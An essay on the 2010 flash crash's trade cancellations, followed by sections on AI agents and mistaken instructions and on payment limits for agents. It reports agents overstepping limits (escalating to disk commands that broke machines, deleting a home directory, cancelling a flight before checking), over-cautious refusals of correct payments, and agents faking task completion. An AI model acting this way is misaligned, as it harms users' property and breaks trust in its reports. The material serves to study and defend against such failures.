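| Trades | 20,761 |
| Trades at less than five cents | 7,416 |
| Securities, out of 7,878 traded | 326 |
| Exchange-traded funds among them | 227 |
| Shares | 5.6 million |
| Value of those shares at 2:40 prices | $212.4 million |

In the month before the crash, the exchanges had cancelled about 118 trades a day. The cancelled trades from 6 May included about 2,500 made before 2:40 or after 3:00, and more than 1,100 priced less than 60% away from the 2:40 price, so officials presumably cancelled some trades on other grounds.

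Exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like a company's and usually follow an index, made up 70% of the affected securities. The regulators' staff counted how far below the 2:40 price these funds traded in the 20 minutes under review:

| Distance below the 2:40 price | Trades | Shares | Under the 60% line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 17,321 | 5.1 million | Stood |
| 30% to 60% | 4,340 | 1.4 million | Stood |
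| 60% to 90% | 2,038 | 0.7 million | Cancelled |
| 90% to 100% | 9,042 | 3.3 million | Cancelled |

In 1,148 of the trades that stood, shares sold for 50% to 60% less than their price at 2:40. The sellers received $7.7 million for shares that had been worth between $15 million and $19 million.

Remmers Report (2010), a personal blog relaying Reuters, describes the fury of people whose stop orders had sold their shares at prices just short of the cancellation threshold. Buyers whose trades the exchanges cancelled were also angry, and said they should not be punished for stepping in to support the market.

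### A cancelled purchase and a sale that stands

Suppose a fund trades at $40 at 2:40. At 2:47 a trader buys 1,000 shares of it at $15, and a minute later she sells them at $20. She thinks she has made $5,000.

She bought at 62.5% below the 2:40 price and sold at 50% below it. That evening the exchange cancels the purchase and lets the sale stand, so she gets her $15,000 back but owes 1,000 shares. The next morning the fund costs $38 a share.

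| | What the trader expected | After the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the shares | $15,000 | $38,000 |
| Received from the sale | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Result | $5,000 profit | $18,000 loss |

The person who sold to her at $15 has the shares back, while the person who bought from her at $20 owns shares worth $38 each. That buyer has gained $18,000 at her expense, although the two of them had equally good reason to suspect the prices they paid.

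She might have offset her purchase by selling index futures instead of the fund itself. The cancellation would then have removed the fund and left her with a short futures position, which would lose money as the market recovered. Four of the nine letters the SEC received about the new rules raised this risk of being left with one side of a trade, and all four favored adjusting prices over cancelling trades.

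How much an adjustment would have helped the trader depends on the new price. If the exchange had raised her purchase price to $16, she would have kept a $4,000 profit, but the seller would have recovered only $1,000. If it had raised the price to $38, the seller would have recovered nearly everything and she would have lost $18,000, the same as before. In either case someone would have borne the cost of the false price, but an adjustment would have spared her the overnight risk that the fund might open even higher.

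Canada's market regulator cancelled or repriced trades in four securities from the afternoon of 6 May 2010, and changed the price of 50 trades in a pipeline fund to $9.00 (Langton, 2010, *IIROC cancels trades in response to market volatility*).

### Choosing a number after the event

Before 6 May, the exchanges' rules had a published threshold of 10% for errors in five or more securities. The exchanges could not cancel trades closer to the reference price than that, but they could choose a higher percentage. A trader at 2:45 therefore knew that a trade 5% away would stand, but could not know whether one 40% away would. By the time officials chose the threshold, prices had recovered and anyone could work out who would gain from a threshold of 50% or 60%. According to Remmers Report, a Nasdaq executive called the chosen figure a compromise. In its September order, the SEC (2010) criticized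 the process as unclear and thought it had added to investors' confusion.

The exchanges had a good reason to set the threshold above 10%. The whole market had just fallen by more than 5%, so a price 12% down was not obviously an error. In exchange-traded funds alone, a 10% threshold would have cancelled about 21,700 more trades, roughly doubling the total, and many of those sellers had probably meant to sell at whatever price they could get. The staff called 60% "relatively high", since exchanges typically used 10% to 20% for an error in one or a few securities.

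This justifies the size of the threshold, but not setting it after the crash. The exchanges could have published a higher threshold for market-wide events years earlier, which would also have saved time on the day. BATS, one of the exchanges, said that deciding on the percentage had delayed the announcement of the cancellations.

### Trades on either side of the line

As with the thresholds for single trades, the 60% line meant that someone who sold the $40 fund at $15.90 got full relief and someone who sold it at $16.10 got none. Defenders of fixed thresholds usually reply that traders can plan around a known line, and that any other way of sorting thousands of trades would cause its own disputes. An exchange could remove the jump in relief at $16 by repricing every lower sale to exactly $16, but someone who had sold at one cent would still have lost 60%.

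Fixed thresholds can also give traders an incentive to manipulate which one applies. The Investment Company Institute, a trade group for investment funds, wrote to the SEC about a proposal to raise the threshold for canceling trades from 10% to 30% when an event grew to 20 securities. If an event involved 19 securities, someone who had bought shares 15% below their earlier price could keep them by causing an erroneous trade in one more. The SEC answered that it would pursue manipulation and watch for distortions during the trial period, but this left the incentive in place.

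### Relief for careless sellers

Sellers could have prevented sales at a cent by using limit orders, as careful traders did, so cancelling those sales spares them losses that resulted from their own choice. Not all of these sellers were small investors with stop orders. Of the cancelled trades at less than five cents, 74% were short sales, meaning the seller did not own the shares and had usually borrowed them. Many of those short sellers were probably professionals.

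But the buyers at a cent had been careless too. Most were market makers who had posted stub quotes they did not intend to trade at, so cancelling the trades took away a windfall. Sellers also still faced a heavy penalty for carelessness, because the high threshold for cancellation meant they could lose more than half the value of a holding and get no relief.

An exchange can also charge for reviewing errors. In Singapore, a firm that has made an error pays S$1,000 for each review request that SGX accepts, whatever the result (SGX, 2019). The fee discourages trivial requests, but it will hardly deter a firm facing a loss of S$500,000.

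The objection seems stronger against someone who types an extra zero than against most sellers on 6 May. Stop orders that had been sensible precautions for years became dangerous that afternoon because so many executed at once.

### Buyers who stay away

In a crash the market needs people willing to buy, and the risk of cancellation falls on exactly those people. The trader in the example stood to gain $5,000 if both her trades survived and to lose $18,000 if only the sale did. If p is the chance that the exchange cancels only her purchase, she should expect to break even when

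(1 − p) × $5,000 = p × $18,000, so p = 5 ÷ 23 ≈ 22%.

If she thinks the chance is higher than that, she does better to stay out.

When automated systems shut down on 6 May, traders had to decide what to do next. According to FOW, they told the regulators they had considered whether the prices came from bad data, how the moves affected their risk limits and profits, and whether their trades might later be cancelled. GETCO, a trading firm, wrote to the SEC that uncertainty about cancellations does the most harm in volatile markets. Some firms trade less until they know what they own, and others make speculative trades to protect positions they may not have.

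It is hard to tell how much cancellation mattered among these worries. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014), a paper on fast trading, attributes the withdrawal to firms' doubts about their data feeds. It mentions the cancellations as a later event and does not test whether fear of them kept buyers away. The firms also had a reason to tell regulators that cancellations were harmful, since cancellations often left them worse off. Some large firms did withdraw, but the regulators' staff found that the ten largest suppliers of buy and sell orders on each exchange, taken together, supplied more as trading grew heavier.

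A more convincing study would compare crashes under different published thresholds and measure how quickly bids returned at prices just inside and just outside each threshold.

Publishing the threshold in advance answers part of this objection. With a 30% threshold and a $40 reference price, the cutoff is $28, so a buyer at $29 knows the trade will stand and can resell at once. A buyer at $27 knows the trade will probably be cancelled. That buyer can still hold the shares and get the money back if it is, but has little reason to bid, so a published threshold may leave few buyers below the cutoff.

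### Genuine price moves

By the evening of 6 May, nearly everyone could see that the lowest prices had been false, because they had lasted only seconds or minutes. Other cases are harder to judge. Suppose a drug company's shares trade at $40, and it announces a failed trial during a crash that affects 20 or more securities. Someone then sells at $26, a 35% drop that may exactly reflect what the company is now worth. Under a 30% threshold, the exchange cancels the sale.

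Two years before its own accident, Knight Capital asked the SEC for an approach based on principles instead of numbers, particularly to handle rarely traded shares and news that forces investors to revalue a company. The SEC preferred numbers. It relied on the exchanges' traditional practice of cancelling a trade only when its price was so far from the market that both sides "should have been on notice". A wide threshold reduces the number of genuine trades that exchanges cancel, but only someone who reads the news can distinguish the drug company from Accenture.

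### What the September rules settled

On 10 September 2010 the SEC approved the exchanges' new rules, and its *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) approved FINRA's. The rules set the 30% threshold that still applies to events in 20 or more securities, and exchanges could no longer choose a higher one. The rules also dropped "extraordinary market conditions or other circumstances" as a ground for departing from the percentages.

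In a repeat of 6 May, traders would therefore know the threshold for cancelling trades in advance, and it would be lower. The lower threshold would have cancelled another 4,340 of that afternoon's trades in exchange-traded funds. The trader in the example would have had both her purchase at $15 and her sale at $20 cancelled, leaving her with no gain or loss.

The new threshold still produces mismatched trades, but at different prices. If she had bought at $27 and sold at $29, her purchase would again have been cancelled and her sale would have stood. Nearly identical trades would still be treated differently, and careless sellers would still get relief.

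Themis Trading's *More Robot Dancing and Flash Crashing*, a post on the trading firm's blog, criticizes another consequence. Late one afternoon, a basket order in healthcare shares executed at absurd prices on Nasdaq. About 50 minutes later, Nasdaq cancelled the trades that were 30% or more away from the earlier price, and other exchanges followed. Anyone else trading one of those shares was protected only if the price was at least 30% off, rather than 5% or 10%, because the basket order had hit many other shares too.

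The SEC also left the exchanges some discretion. In an event affecting 20 or more securities, they still choose the period under review and the time from which the reference price is taken. BlackRock, a large fund manager, therefore doubted that the rules would be much less arbitrary. A fund might trade at $50 at 2:40 and $46 at 2:44, after which someone sells at $33. If the exchanges use the 2:40 price as the reference, the sale is 34% down and they cancel it, but if they use the 2:44 price, it is 28% down and stands.

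### The case for keeping some discretion

The events of 6 May are the best argument for discretion. Under the published threshold of 10%, the exchanges would have cancelled tens of thousands of trades, many of them probably genuine. They avoided this only because they could choose a higher threshold. People write rules with past events in mind, and the next crash may not resemble those events. In June 2024 the exchanges let purchases of Berkshire Hathaway shares stand at prices far above their normal value because the prices were within the published bands.

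BATS defended a narrower kind of discretion. It told the SEC that the last sale is sometimes the wrong reference price, so an exchange must be able to use another. For errors in fewer than five securities, it also wanted to keep considering factors such as news and trading halts.

Singapore's exchange, SGX, goes further and may consider factors such as how easily the security was trading and how much money would be lost if the trade stood or the exchange cancelled it. An officer applying that test to the trader in the example could see that she had already resold the shares, and could weigh her $18,000 loss against the seller's.

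An officer cannot review 20,761 trades individually in an evening. At five minutes a trade, it would take about 1,730 hours. Case-by-case judgment is practical only for small events, and the September rules largely limited it to those.

Discretion over the reference price is also easier to defend than discretion over the percentage. An officer who picks a reference price is trying to establish what the security was worth just before the trouble began, whereas no fact about 6 May could have settled whether the right threshold was 50% or 60%. But as the fund at $50 and $46 shows, the choice of moment can also determine whether a trade is cancelled, so the exchanges should publish how they will choose it.

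## Whether AI agents notice evidently wrong instructions

After the flash crash of 2010, American markets largely replaced officers' judgment with fixed percentages. AI agents bring back some of that judgment because their language models can read an instruction in context and may recognize that it makes no sense. But in experiments in 2025, most agents carried on with contradictory or impossible instructions. The newest models did much better in a late 2026 test, provided that something they read revealed the mistake.

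### Whose slip it is

Suppose a user means to pay a supplier $500 and her agent pays $5,000. She may have typed the extra zero herself, or the agent may have added it.

Markets use different defences against mistaken instructions and mistakes in carrying them out. If the user made the slip, as the Citigroup trader did, a check has to compare the instruction with something outside it, such as the user's usual payments. A soft warning can also help, because the user knows what they meant. If the agent made the slip, the case is closer to Knight Capital's, where the software multiplied correct customer orders. The best defence then is to compare the agent's action with the instruction it received. That check would stop a $5,000 payment on a $500 instruction, but not if the user had typed $5,000 by mistake.

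Price bands and cancellation rules work the same way in both cases, because they look only at the price of the trade.

A warning about an agent's own mistake should go to the user rather than to the agent, because an agent that has misread a number may well confirm it if asked.

Agents' own mistakes often come from a false belief about the system they are working in. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that assumed a slow web page had loaded and acted on the wrong person's profile. In July 2026, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mistook a folder's location and deleted a user's home directory, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026). The user's instruction did not cause the error in either case.

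### Carrying on with impossible tasks

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested whether computer-use agents, which operate a desktop with a mouse and keyboard, pursue a user's goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible. They call this tendency "blind goal-directedness". They ran nine models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4, on 90 tasks they had written. Another model judged whether each agent had tried to go ahead and whether it had succeeded, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers about 94% of the time on a sample of 48 runs.

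Thirty of the tasks had contradictory or infeasible goals. On average, the agents tried to carry out 87.4% of them, ranging from 70% for Claude Opus 4 to 96.6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They completed only 28.9%, but nearly half of the 30 were impossible to complete.

One task looks much like a fat-finger error. The user asks for a 20,000 GB swap partition, which is disk space used as spare memory, on a 54 GB disk. Claude Sonnet 4 called this "both unsafe and unrealistic" but entered the number because the user had requested it. A check against the disk's size would have shown that the request was about 370 times too large. When the ordinary disk program failed, some agents switched to more powerful commands, which sometimes left the test machine unable to start.

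One version of the prompt told agents to pause before each step and consider whether to proceed, which helped, but not enough. Over all 90 tasks, it reduced how often Claude Opus 4 tried to go ahead from 63.3% to 21.1%, and how often GPT-4.1 did from 84.4% to 44.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 had this instruction when it noticed the problem with the partition and carried on.

These rates don't show how often agents would follow an ordinary user's mistakes, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably provoked the behavior. They also didn't include sound versions of the tasks for comparison, so an agent that refused everything would have scored very well. Newer models have since replaced all nine models they tested.

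### Testing both kinds of mistake

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask about the other. For example, a user asks for a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a law, but in the version the agent should question, the official register lists the 2025 draft as the approved one. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and guessing scores at most 25%.

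The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models got less than half. Each pair requires two correct decisions, so these scores understate how often the models decide correctly. An agent that was right 77% of the time on each version, independently, would get about 59% of the pairs right. A 77% success rate would still be poor for an agent that handles payments.

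Some agents acted first and objected afterwards. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat and then reported the problem, which left the user without a flight. The "chase and cancel" systems that American regulators rejected for brokers have the same weakness, and a late objection helps even less when the action cannot be reversed.

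The pairs covered eight kinds of problem, including missing details, conflicting requirements and failed tools, but not implausible numbers. Each model ran each task only once, so the scores don't measure consistency. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, their newest models in the test.

It is also hard to measure whether an agent has recognized that a task is impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes agents that gave correct answers even though the experimenters had removed tools the tasks required. In 91 of 100 such cases checked by hand, the agent had written an answer without using any of the required tools. It may have memorized the answer from public test data.

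### When a record contradicts the user

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested agents on instructions they could find to be doubtful or wrong by checking the records. In one of the 16 templates, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but two reservations match and the agent cannot undo a cancellation. The researchers ran each of 36 earlier agents five times per template, for 80 runs in each condition. They then ran the newest models they could get in October 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) in selected conditions.

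| What the search showed | Earlier agents acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96% to 100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93% to 100% |
| One of two matches, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The earlier agents often acted even when a count on the screen showed a second reservation. Most of them could report the count correctly when asked separately, so they had the information but didn't use it. The newest models always opened the second record and then stopped.

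A second set of 16 templates comes closer to testing evident errors. A user asks the agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. Of the 31 earlier agents that ran these tasks, 27 acted reliably when the user's claim was true. These 27 went ahead 95% of the time when the folder was empty and 28% of the time when it was not. When the user didn't say the folder was empty, they went ahead 83% and 67% of the time, respectively. The newest models never acted on a false claim.

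The extra sentence made the agents much better at telling the two cases apart because it gave them something to check. The same approach might work for amounts. If a user writes "pay $5,000 for the March invoice" instead of just "pay $5,000", the agent can look up the invoice and find that it is for $500. None of these experiments tested this, but it would be easy to test.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that if everything an agent can read is the same whether the instruction is right or wrong, any agent will act equally often in both cases unless it asks first. The second row of the table shows this, since even the newest models acted nearly every time when the search hid the other reservation. Likewise, if a client types 5,000 shares instead of 500, and nothing in her past orders or messages makes 5,000 look odd, a better model won't help catch the error.

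In a simulated shop, researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the one asking for help. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations. Requiring the customer's street in the lookup as well brought the task completion rate nearly back to its level before the second customer was added, without the need for a more cautious model.

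### The agent that gave away its tokens

In February 2026, an experimental trading agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger about 52 million cryptocurrency tokens when it was apparently trying to send about $300 worth. Its developer, an OpenAI employee named Nik Pash, gives his explanation in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash.

Pash had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and an account on X. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave it 5% of the supply. The agent got into a pattern of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who asked for money. According to Pash, the error happened as follows:

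1. The agent's session crashed because the name of a software tool was longer than the 200 characters allowed.
2. Pash started a new session. The agent's notes were still on disk, but its conversation history was not loaded, and the gift of tokens appeared only there.
3. He told the agent to read its old conversations. It picked up the habit of giving tokens away but not the fact that it already owned 52 million of them.
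4. A user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens.
5. It checked its balance only after the purchase, took all 52 million tokens to be the ones it had just bought, and sent them.

If Pash is right, the agent made the mistake by itself. Like the Citigroup trader, it checked a number but drew the wrong conclusion from it. It could have found the mistake by calculating the tokens' value, since $300 could not have bought tokens worth more than $400,000. A limit on each payment would also have stopped the transfer.

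The transfer and what followed are better documented than the cause. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* cites blockchain data showing that the recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes, reportedly for around $40,000. It values the tokens at $441,000 at the time of the transfer, while *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) values them at about $250,000. Both figures are higher than a quick sale could have raised, because there were too few buyers for so many tokens.

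The only evidence for the cause is Pash's own explanation. SolanaFloor repeats it without independent evidence and reports that traders wondered whether the incident was a publicity stunt. There was a motive for one, because trading in the token earned fees for the agent's wallet, and about $42 million worth was traded within a day. Pash said the wallet held over $300,000 at the end of the day of the transfer.

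Other explanations have less support. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the transfer to a misreading of the stranger's request, but that summary is machine-written. A misread balance explains better than a mistyped amount why the agent sent everything it held, although Sikder reports that it sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, which might suggest three extra zeros.

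Pash's account is detailed and doesn't flatter him, so it is probably true. But it is only one case, and the agent's developer had encouraged it to do whatever it liked with the money.

### Model judgment and fixed thresholds

A model can catch errors that no percentage threshold would. In the folder example, one item is an ordinary number and is wrong only because the user said there were none. A model that reads the news could also let a trade stand when a share's price has fallen sharply for a good reason, which a fixed threshold cannot do.

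Against this, a threshold gives the same answer every time. The earlier agents in Zhao and colleagues' test ran at a setting that makes a model's output vary between runs, so the same agent could stop in one run and act in the next. Suppose an agent wrongly goes ahead 28% of the time, and a program automatically resends any instruction the agent refuses. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the mistake gets through within three attempts is

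1 − 0.72³ ≈ 63%.

A hard block would reject the instruction all three times.

An agent's judgment also depends on settings that its user may never see. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of one model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%. At high effort, it acted on doubtful requests less than 5% of the time and still carried out nearly all the sound ones. A firm that lowered this setting to save money could weaken its error checks without noticing.

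More caution can also stop agents from carrying out correct instructions. Adding one line that told agents to do only what the user's words authorized cut the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54% to 9% when the search count included a second record. But for most of them, it also cut acting by more than 20 percentage points when there was only one record and nothing was wrong. The newest models had a similar weakness. If the search result said that other records might match, they acted less than 15% of the time, even when no other record existed. Asking the user was reasonable because they could not see whether there was another match, but a user who got that question every day would soon stop reading it.

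Even without such a note, the newest models failed to act in up to 4% of runs when there was a single matching record. At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 correct payments would hold up as many as 400. A fixed limit can cause as many false alarms, but a firm can test it on last year's payments and see exactly which ones it would have stopped.

None of these experiments compared a model with a fixed limit on the same instructions. A useful test would mix payments that are 10, 100 or 1,000 times too large with genuine but unusual payments, and repeat each one many times.

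It should also count how often agents change a number without asking. Shayegani and colleagues saw agents make up missing transfer amounts, so an agent might plausibly "correct" an amount that looked wrong. If a user who normally pays $500 means to pay a $5,000 deposit, an agent that pays $500 instead has created an error.

Silently correcting an instruction can change one that was right, and even when the instruction is wrong, the correction can hide evidence of the error. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's system hid such evidence when it changed the ¥1 price on Mizuho's J-Com order to a plausible ¥572,000. Asking the user avoids both problems, and American agency law also supports asking. According to a 1958 statement of that law quoted by Zhao and colleagues, an agent who should realize that an instruction can be read in conflicting ways is ordinarily not authorized to act on it.

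## Checks on amount, size and frequency before an AI agent acts

An agent can ask about a wrong amount only if it notices the error, but a fixed limit catches any amount above it even if the agent notices nothing. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to trading accounts and credit cards, with controls that cap how much an agent can trade or spend in total. These caps do little about a mistaken amount that falls below them. To catch one, a check needs a normal figure to compare the amount with, such as a market price, and most of what agents do has no market price.

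### Robinhood's trading accounts and card

Robinhood customers can connect an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use other companies' services. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances and order history of all the customer's accounts but can trade only in one dedicated account. The comparison site Finder reports that about 200,000 customers have opened such accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion through them, or roughly $8,000 per customer. At first the agents could trade only shares, but they can now trade options and cryptocurrency too.

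The money in the dedicated account works like the limit a broker sets on a client's total exposure. A customer who deposits $10,000 and lets the agent buy shares can lose at most $10,000. But this limit wouldn't stop the agent from buying $5,000 of a share when the customer asked for $500.

Robinhood offers a check on single orders but relies on the agent to run it. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one command that simulates a share order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. Because the commands are separate, an agent can apparently place an order without simulating it first. The warnings also go to the agent, which may not pass them on if it has misread an amount.

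Customers can ask an outside agent to show them each order before placing it, or they can let it trade without confirmation. The agent writes the preview itself, so the preview could differ from the order it actually places. A preview that the broker generates from the order would be safer. In September 2026 Robinhood added agents that run inside its own app. Its *Put institutional power to work* says that customers approve each trade these agents make unless they turn this setting off. Finder reports that the approval setting is not yet available to all customers with outside agents.

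A customer can disconnect an agent with one tap. This resembles the kill switch that European trading firms must have, but that switch also cancels every unexecuted order. Under the agreement for Robinhood's in-app agents, disabling an agent stops new instructions but leaves in place any orders the broker has already received. The agreement also allows automated tasks that run as often as once a minute and keep trading until the customer pauses them, though the product page still lists scheduled trading as coming soon. A customer who sees an agent buying the wrong share should therefore disconnect it first and then cancel any open orders.

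The credit card has a firmer limit. The agent gets the number of a separate virtual card, and customers approve each purchase unless they turn approvals off, in which case they must set a monthly limit, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*. Fortune (2026) reports that customers can also ask for a notification when a purchase exceeds a chosen amount. The payment companies Stripe and Ramp also offer virtual cards for agents, and Visa and Mastercard have introduced services to process and secure payments by agents.

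These settings offer nothing between requiring approval for every purchase and requiring it for none. In its launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) suggests telling an agent to buy the ingredients for a cake without spending more than $50. The $50 cap is only an instruction to the agent. If the monthly limit is $1,000 and the agent spends $500 on ingredients, it has ignored the instruction but stayed within the limit. A notification would alert the customer to the purchase but not stop it. A setting that required approval only for purchases above, say, $100 would stop this one without interrupting the customer over smaller ones.

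### What American brokers must check

The Market Access Rule almost certainly covers an order from a customer's AI agent once a broker sends it to an exchange, although the rule doesn't mention AI. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes the rule as applying to firms that provide market access to their customers "or any other person". SEC staff already apply it to computer-generated orders, and it shouldn't matter whether the computer runs a simple formula or a language model.

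The broker whose connection the order uses must check it, not the customer or the company that built the agent. If the customer's broker passes the order to another firm, that firm must check it before sending it to an exchange. An order that a market maker fills from its own inventory never reaches an exchange and may fall outside the rule.

Robinhood tells customers that they assume all the risk of an agent's orders, and that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit outside agents. These terms don't conflict with the rule, which requires brokers to check orders regardless of what program generated them. The contract may determine whether the customer or Robinhood bears a loss, but it can't release a broker from its duty to regulators.

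However, the rule mainly protects brokers and markets. A broker could comply by setting a limit that blocks orders above $2 million, which would not help a customer whose agent bought $5,000 of shares instead of $500.

In its oversight report, FINRA warns that AI agents may go beyond what the user intended or authorized. It suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee the agent, how to track its actions and what guardrails should restrict it. The advice is for firms that use agents themselves, and it contains no numbers. Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, adds in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. That is a good reason to write limits down. A clerk who has paid a firm's bills for years knows without being told that $120,000 is too much for printer paper, but an agent may not. Ruppert lists agents that execute trades among the types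 firms are starting to explore, but his post creates no new requirements.

Another FINRA executive, Steve Randich, told a conference that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He also wanted people at each firm to be accountable for what its AI systems do, which he thought would matter more as the systems became more autonomous.

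Some members of Congress doubt that the existing rules are clear enough. In June 2026 Foster and Sherman (2026) wrote to the SEC's chairman about brokers' responsibilities when agents trade for small investors. In their press release, they also ask what responsibilities AI developers have and whether current securities law is sufficient. Lawyers writing on LexBlog point out that an agent that chooses trades might be giving investment advice, in which case someone would have to decide whether the adviser is the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the agent. The answers could determine who pays for a bad trade, but they probably won't change the broker's duty to check the order.

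### What to compare an action with

With no last sale to serve as a reference price, a user or firm has to find a substitute.

| Action | Figure to compare it with | Example that should raise a question |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a bill | The amount on the invoice, or earlier payments to that supplier | $12,000 for a $1,200 invoice |
| Refunding a customer | What the customer paid | $400 back on a $40 purchase |
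| Deleting files | The number deleted in similar tasks | 30,000 files, when a cleanup usually removes 50 |
| Sending a message | The usual number of recipients | 8,000 recipients for a note to a team of 12 |

An invoice is a better check than a reference price in one way, because it gives the exact amount due. A trade at $41 may be correct when the last sale was at $40, but a payment of $1,300 on a $1,200 invoice needs an explanation. The comparison works only if the invoice amount comes from somewhere other than the agent. If the agent misreads the $1,200 invoice as $12,000 and enters that figure as both the amount due and the payment, the two will match and the check will miss the error.

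Checking a payment against its invoice won't catch an extra zero that the supplier typed, and a deposit or a gift may have no invoice. Past payments can help in these cases, but they are a much rougher guide than the share price is for a trade. A heavily traded share rarely moves 5% in a few seconds, whereas one supplier's bills can easily vary by a factor of four, so a 5% threshold would stop nearly every payment. The limit has to be a multiple of the usual amount, which means many smaller errors will pass.

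The median of past payments is a safer basis for a payment limit than the average. Suppose a system questions any payment above three times the average of the last ten. If all ten were $1,200, the limit is $3,600. A mistaken payment of $3,600 would go through and raise the average to $1,440 and the limit to $4,320. A mistaken order can shift a price band in the same way. The median would still be $1,200, so a limit of three times the median would stay at $3,600.

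The person whose money or files are at stake should set the limit. In a firm, it should be set by someone other than the employee who instructs the agent, so that one person can't make a mistake and also raise the limit that would have caught it. Few people will work out limits from their own bank statements, so a payment company could suggest some based on the customer's past payments and let the customer change them.

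The system should refuse an action only if a correct instruction of that size is very unlikely, and should ask the user about an action that is merely unusual. Users also need a way to override the refusal of a correct payment, preferably for that payment alone.

Some errors show up only in the total, so a cumulative limit should count pending as well as completed payments, across every agent the user runs. If three agents may each pay $20,000 a day, the user's real limit is $60,000. The system should also keep a total for each invoice, because an agent that can't pay $12,000 at once might pay $4,000 three times. It could do this without any bad intent. In the tests of impossible tasks, some agents that failed with an ordinary command tried a more powerful one, and splitting a payment would be a similar way to finish the task.

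### Why the agent should not control the limit

A user could write "never pay more than $5,000" in the agent's instructions. This will often work, but it relies on the same model that may misread an amount to check it. The model may also apply the instruction in one run and overlook it in the next. Finder notes that researchers have found trading agents vulnerable to manipulated data, and a web page that can trick an agent into making a payment may also trick it into ignoring the limit.

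An agent is also unreliable at keeping a running total. The trading agent Lobstar Wilde lost track of 52 million tokens when its session crashed. If an agent loses its record of having already paid $19,000 today, it will start counting again from zero.

Robinhood's card avoids these problems. The agent can see the monthly limit, but the customer changes it in the app, which the agent can't access. Someone who tricks the agent can make it spend whatever remains of that month's limit but can't raise the limit.

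However, an outside limit applies only to the payment method it covers. If the agent uses a browser in which a shop has saved the customer's ordinary credit card, the agent can pay with that card instead. The customer needs to remove the agent's access to other payment methods before relying on the limit.

The payment system also has less information than the agent about what the customer wanted. It receives a $500 charge from a grocery store, but not the instruction to spend at most $50 on a cake. Robinhood says its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did if a payment looks wrong. It would be better to compare them before the payment. For example, a payment company could issue a virtual card for the cake alone, with a limit of $50. The customer would have to spend a few seconds setting the limit, which may be too much trouble for a cake but not for a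 larger purchase, such as a holiday.

### Three limits for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a small firm lets an agent pay its suppliers. Its past invoices have a median of $1,200 and a maximum of $4,800. The firm's payment system applies three limits:

- It asks an employee to approve any payment above $5,000.
- It refuses any payment above $50,000.
- It lets the agent pay at most $20,000 a day without approval.

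Payments that an employee has approved don't count towards the $20,000. If they did, the system would block a $30,000 payment even after the employee had approved it, and the $50,000 limit would never matter.

| Amount the agent tries to pay | Correct amount | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | $1,200 | Refuses |
| $12,000 | $1,200 | Asks |
| $9,000 | $9,000 | Asks |
| $4,800 | $480 | Pays |
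| $2,100 | $1,200 | Pays |
| $1,200, repeatedly | $1,200, once | Stops after the sixteenth payment |

The system treats the mistaken $12,000 and the correct $9,000 the same way, because both are larger than anything the firm has paid before. The employee can tell them apart only by looking at the invoices, so the system should show the invoice next to the question.

The fourth and fifth payments are wrong, but they look like ordinary bills. With these limits, an extra zero on any invoice of $500 or less goes through without a question. The firm then overpays by at most $4,500, which won't ruin it. Requiring payments to match their invoices would catch both errors.

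The daily limit stops the repeated payments because

16 × $1,200 = $19,200,

and a seventeenth would bring the total to $20,400. By then the firm has paid $18,000 too much. If the agent pays once a minute, this takes about a quarter of an hour. A check for duplicates would have stopped the second payment, unless the agent had changed something each time, such as the reference number. A limit on the number of payments could also have helped. If the firm normally pays four bills a day, the system could ask for approval after eight, and the agent would have paid $9,600 by then.

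If the daily total resets at midnight, an agent that goes wrong shortly before can make sixteen payments on each side of midnight and pay out $38,400 in all. Counting payments over the last 24 hours instead prevents this.

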